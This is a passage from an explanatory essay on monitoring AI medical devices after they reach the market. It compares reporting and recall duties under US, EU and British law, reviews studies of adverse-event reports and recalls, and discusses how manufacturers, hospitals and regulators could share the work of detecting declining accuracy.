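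Doctors' organisations weren't convinced by the pilot. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of it only after launch and recommended suspending it immediately, but the state didn't. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, although the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of that report, says that doctors were still checking every decision, that Doctronic hoped to end those checks soon, and that the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat.

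Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company greatly changes a system after its adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The agreement bars Doctronic from using it for any other service and requires written approval for changes to the proposal, but the state can approve those changes without a new trial. The state has also widened the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots as of 9 October, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's first 12 months end in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

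## Post-market surveillance: duties and practice

Regulators of ordinary medical devices need grounds before they can restrict a product, whereas Utah can end Doctronic's pilot at will. Post-market surveillance, the collection and assessment of evidence about a product after it goes on sale, should supply those grounds. Regulators depend mainly on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems.

Suppose a hospital uses software to screen retinal photographs of 2,000 people with diabetes a year, and 200 of them have retinopathy. The software used to detect 87% of those cases, so it missed 26 a year. Blinded experts then re-read a sample of the photographs for the hospital and estimate that the software now detects only 77%, which means it misses 46 cases a year. Nobody has yet traced an injury to the software, and no other hospital has reported a change.

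These are the main binding rules that apply to the discovery:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the manufacturer look for such a drop? | It must investigate complaints and manage risks, but needs a specific monitoring plan only if the FDA imposes one | Yes, under a written surveillance plan | Yes, under a written surveillance plan |
| Must the hospital report it? | Only if the software may have contributed to a death or serious injury, within 10 working days | National law decides | Device law doesn't require it |
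| How soon must the manufacturer report a serious case? | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health | The same as in the EU |
| Who can take the product off the market? | The manufacturer, or the FDA if serious harm is reasonably probable | The manufacturer or the national authority | The manufacturer or the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |

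In all three places the hospital can simply stop using the software the same day, as Michigan's did with its sepsis alerts.

### Reporting the drop to the FDA

Under Part 803 of the federal device regulations, American hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to it. They normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, and they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report anything, including problems with software used in primary care.

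The hospital in the example has a statistical estimate and no injured patient, so it probably doesn't have to report anything. If it tells the manufacturer anyway, the manufacturer has a wider duty and must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include the claims on the label. A confirmed fall from a labelled 87% to 77% could therefore count as a reportable malfunction, since missed retinopathy can lead to permanent loss of sight.

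The manufacturer might reply that the sample was too small, or that the hospital had screened patients whom the label excludes. The duty might still apply in the second case, because the American rules also cover events to which user error contributed. But someone first has to decide that the drop is real, and the regulations set no statistical test for that.

If the manufacturer corrects or withdraws the software to reduce a risk to health, Part 806 requires it to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting that action. A software fix can count as a recall even if the product isn't removed. Most recalls begin with the manufacturer, but the FDA can order one only after finding a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. For some devices, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to carry out a surveillance study.

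### The FDA's draft advice on monitoring

These reporting rules apply once somebody has found a problem. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on 7 January 2025, advises manufacturers on how to look for problems. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and only the cited statutes and regulations are binding.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in performance and for their possible causes. These include a different mix of patients, a change in how common the disease is, shifts in the inputs, changes in users or their behaviour, and faults in the data pipeline, such as missing values and duplicate records. A good plan would describe how the manufacturer will correct problems and how it will tell users what the monitoring has found. In the hospital example, the manufacturer might learn that a camera update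 had preceded the drop and warn other hospitals with the same camera.

Whether a manufacturer has to submit such a plan depends on how its product reaches the market:

- A 510(k) clearance rests on similarity to a device already on sale. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for it, unless the rules for that type of device do.
- A De Novo request, the route LumineticsCore took, creates a new type of device. The FDA may make monitoring a "special control", which then binds later devices of the same type.
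- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, and the FDA may make monitoring a condition of approval.

The FDA expects every manufacturer to have a monitoring plan within its quality system, the procedures it uses to control design, complaints and corrections. But the agency generally doesn't assess compliance with quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k) application, so a manufacturer's plan could be excellent or poor without the FDA ever having read it.

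FDA wants these plans because users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when the process is highly automated, or when one professional uses the software and another does the follow-up. Eye screening has both features, and the clinic worker who takes the photographs may never hear what a specialist found a year later.

The draft is still not final. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary by Yoo and Bailey, lists questions about performance measures, data sources, triggers for a closer look, how people use the devices, and barriers to monitoring. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request imposed no duties, and the questions suggest that the agency was still looking for methods that work in practice.

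FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, which holds documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that staff were still working through the comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). The agency had also lost experts in AI and digital health to staff cuts, though it later reinstated some employees. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved the guidance up to its top priorities for the next 12 months. That makes a final version more likely within the year, although the agency has already gone 21 months without finalising the draft.

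### The European duty to look

European law puts a much more explicit duty on the manufacturer. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a surveillance system for every device, in proportion to its risk. The system must actively gather data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. Article 84 requires a written plan, and an annex sets out its contents, including indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether benefits outweigh risks.

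The manufacturer must also report the results. Under Article 85, manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices prepare a report and update it when necessary. Under Article 86, manufacturers of all other devices prepare a periodic safety update report, at least every year for the two highest risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. For most software, the safety update reports go to the notified body, and national authorities can ask to see them.

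The MDR's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, which fits the hospital's discovery well. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to a serious decline in someone's health, even if no patient has yet gone blind. A manufacturer that accepted the hospital's figures would probably have 15 days to report.

If the manufacturer judged the missed cases not to be serious incidents, Article 88 could still apply. It requires a report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer chooses how to detect such an increase and specifies the method in its surveillance plan. This is the closest that device law comes to a rule for gradual decline, but it relies on counting incidents, and the count won't rise if hospitals never record missed diagnoses as incidents.

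A national authority can require a correction, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the device. The notified body can suspend or restrict the certificate that the device needs to be sold. The hospital's duty to report varies between countries, because the MDR requires governments to encourage reports from health workers and patients but doesn't itself require those reports.

### The AI Act's later start

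Article 72 of the AI Act adds a second monitoring duty for high-risk systems. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers, who will have their own duty to monitor under Article 26.

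The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the hospital's software yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. For uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, it has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The MDR's surveillance duties apply throughout.

When Article 72 takes effect, manufacturers may build its requirements into the surveillance system they already run under the MDR. MDCG 2025-6, non-binding guidance from June 2025, explains how the two laws overlap on this point. For medical devices, the AI Act's separate rule on reporting serious incidents covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital's missed diagnoses would still fall under the MDR's reporting rules.

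In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would lengthen the ordinary deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 30. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the high-risk duties, including Article 72, wouldn't apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, so a manufacturer preparing for August 2028 can't be certain that Article 72 will ever apply to its product.

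### Britain's rules and the AI Airlock

New surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. The British regulations require a surveillance plan, periodic reports and reports of serious incidents on the same timetable as the MDR. They also apply to devices that reach the British market with an EU certificate. The hospital can report its finding through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and the MHRA can restrict the product or require its withdrawal.

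The regulations cover all kinds of device and don't say how large a fall in an AI model's accuracy should cause concern. The expert group hosted by the MHRA suggests judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients (Rotalinti et al.). A sudden ten-point fall with a known cause, such as a new camera setting, might need an immediate halt and a quick repair. The same fall over three years would leave more time to respond but be much easier to miss. These suggestions aren't binding, so manufacturers may use other methods.

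The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test ways to meet the rules for AI devices. FAMOS, the monitoring platform described earlier, took part in the programme's first round. Taking part doesn't count as approval, and the programme's findings create no new duties unless the MHRA or Parliament later acts on them.

### The international draft

Manufacturers that sell in several countries would like to run one monitoring system for all of them. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their approaches, published a draft that could help, the *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93). The draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to use.

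The draft separates continuous operations and monitoring from real-world performance evaluation. Operations and monitoring includes automatic alerts, incident handling and logs, which would record inputs, outputs, times and model versions as far as local law allows. A real-world performance evaluation is a structured study of a particular question, such as whether the software still detects retinopathy in older patients.

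The IMDRF also recommends measuring performance at each site and in each relevant group of patients, with thresholds for action that the manufacturer sets in advance. A national average can hide a drop in performance at a single hospital. If 500 hospitals of equal size use the software and sensitivity falls by ten points in one of them, the average falls by only 0.02 points.

The IMDRF draft also recommends that manufacturers investigate when clinicians often override the software even though its technical measures look normal. Clinicians may have noticed an error that accuracy figures miss, or they may be using the software on patients it was not intended for. For generative devices, the draft suggests keeping records of prompts and answers, with privacy safeguards, to detect use beyond the intended purpose.

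### The 9% figure

A review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them (9.0%). Dolin and colleagues cite this review for the broader claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan.

A manufacturer can plan to review complaints, log the software's outputs and re-read old photographs without starting a prospective study. It can also keep the plan in its quality system, where the public can't see it. Almost all the devices in the review belonged to the FDA's middle risk class, and most such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, for which the FDA generally doesn't require a plan. So even if a manufacturer monitors carefully, its summary would probably not mention surveillance.

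The 9% figure shows that a hospital can rarely find out from the FDA's public summary how a manufacturer intends to monitor its product. The true share of manufacturers with a plan could be well above 9%, and the share that monitor effectively could be above or below that figure.

There is also little public evidence from before devices are sold. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. A hospital that measures a device's sensitivity at 77% may have no good published figure to compare it with.

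### Few reports and few recalls

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024 in two sources: MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, and safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of them (91%).

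Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice. Either the reasons for these recalls came to light in some other way, or the search, which relied on company and product names, missed some reports.

| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No report or notice found | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
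| Report or notice in at least one source | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices with a report were ten times as likely to have been recalled, but this doesn't prove that reports give early warning. The European notices announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may concern the same event. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a problem had ever appeared for a device, but not whether reports came before or after the recall. The higher rate for products with hardware also suggests that many recalls had little to do with a model's accuracy.

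Use problems, meaning failures to use a product as its manufacturer expects, were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Ren and colleagues suggest these may arise when clinics use a device in settings unlike the original ones. If so, better scope checks might have prevented some recalls. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and a confusing screen could lead to the same kind of report.

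The paper also concludes that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. The raw figures support this, since 2.6% of devices with a study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. After adjustment for other differences, however, the evidence for the paper's main message is weak. The estimated recall rate was 39% higher when information was missing, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

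*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found similar totals, with adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI software may be safer than, for example, a surgical instrument, because it can't break inside a patient, but the harm it causes is also much harder to detect.

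### Why a gradual decline leaves few reports

Event reporting works only if someone recognises that an event has occurred. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but when software misses retinopathy, it returns the same "not detected" result as it does for a healthy patient. The miss enters the reporting system only if a doctor later finds the disease, judges that the delay caused serious harm, remembers that the software had cleared the patient, and decides to report it.

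Suppose doctors discover 30% of missed cases, a tenth of those patients have suffered serious harm, and staff report a tenth of those harms as a problem with the software. Then 0.3% of missed cases lead to a report. The fall in sensitivity, which adds 20 missed cases a year at the hospital, has this effect:

| | Before the drop | After the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases a year | 26 | 46 |
| Expected reports a year | 0.08 | 0.14 |
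| Average wait for a report | 13 years | 7 years |

Across 500 such hospitals, the FDA would receive about 39 reports a year before the drop and 39.06 after it, a change too small for any regulator to recognise. The percentages are invented, but reporting would have to be many times more complete for a decline at one hospital to stand out.

Even a doctor who recognises a missed case can't tell whether anything has gone wrong with the software. Of the 46 missed cases a year after the drop, 26 would have occurred anyway, and the individual photographs don't show which ones. The decline is visible only in the rate of missed cases, which a regulator can't calculate from adverse-event reports alone because they don't show how many patients with the disease the software examined.

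Harm from software is also often indirect. It reaches the patient through a doctor's decision or a missed appointment, so the report may blame the doctor, or nobody may write one. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024), the protocol for a review of such reports, predicted particularly low reporting of indirect harm. The reasoning is sound, but the prediction was made before the review's data had been collected.

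Dolin and colleagues add that clinicians tend to check deployed models manually and only occasionally, usually by looking at average performance. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have suffered significant harm.

Hospitals could send regulators counts as well as reports of individual events. If this hospital confirmed all 200 cases and reported that the software had detected 154 of them, anyone could calculate from those counts alone that sensitivity was probably between 71% and 83%, clearly below 87%. The EU's periodic reports could include such counts if hospitals collected them.

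### Who should do the monitoring

The law in all three places gives the main duty to the manufacturer. This makes sense because the manufacturer can compare hospitals, knows when it changed the software, and can send a correction to every customer. It also earns money from the product, so it seems fair for it to pay for the checks. But a manufacturer has a commercial reason to explain away bad results, and it seldom sees the patients' final diagnoses. The IMDRF draft acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals for much of the data they need to track performance.

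Hospitals have those diagnoses, know when a camera changed or a new clinic opened, and can switch the software off. These are strong arguments for the repeated local validation that Youssef and colleagues want, but doing it well takes a lot of specialists' time. A hospital with 30 AI products, each needing 200 expert readings a year, would have to arrange 6,000 readings, which would take 300 hours at three minutes each. Small hospitals would also wait years for enough cases. The survey of local testing described earlier would have counted hospitals that tested only once, before launch, so the share that keep testing may be lower than it suggests.

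A shared service, such as the early attempt FAMOS, could do the calculations for many hospitals. It can apply the same method to competing products and find causes that a single hospital can't. If sensitivity fell in five hospitals that had installed a camera update and stayed the same in 20 that hadn't, the update would be the likely cause. However, the service would have no power to make anyone act, and hospitals would have to trust it with patients' data. A private operator might also hesitate to publish bad news about a product whose maker was a customer.

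Regulators could inspect selected devices to check how well routine monitoring works. If 5% of installations had a serious decline that nobody had noticed, inspecting 60 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. A regulator is independent of the seller and can restrict a product when it finds a fault, and some people would rather rely on inspections than ask everybody to monitor everything. But at 50 products a year, inspecting all 1,357 cleared devices would take about 27 years, so inspections couldn't replace routine monitoring. Regulators would also need specialists for this work, and the FDA has recently been losing them.

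Combining these approaches seems better than choosing one. Manufacturers could set the measures and thresholds and keep the legal duty. Hospitals could provide confirmed diagnoses, with small hospitals using a shared service, and regulators could inspect a random sample. It is still unsettled who would pay for the expert readings. Where the FDA can make monitoring a condition of approval, it could require a minimum number of these readings each year, and the manufacturer could include their cost in the price of the software.
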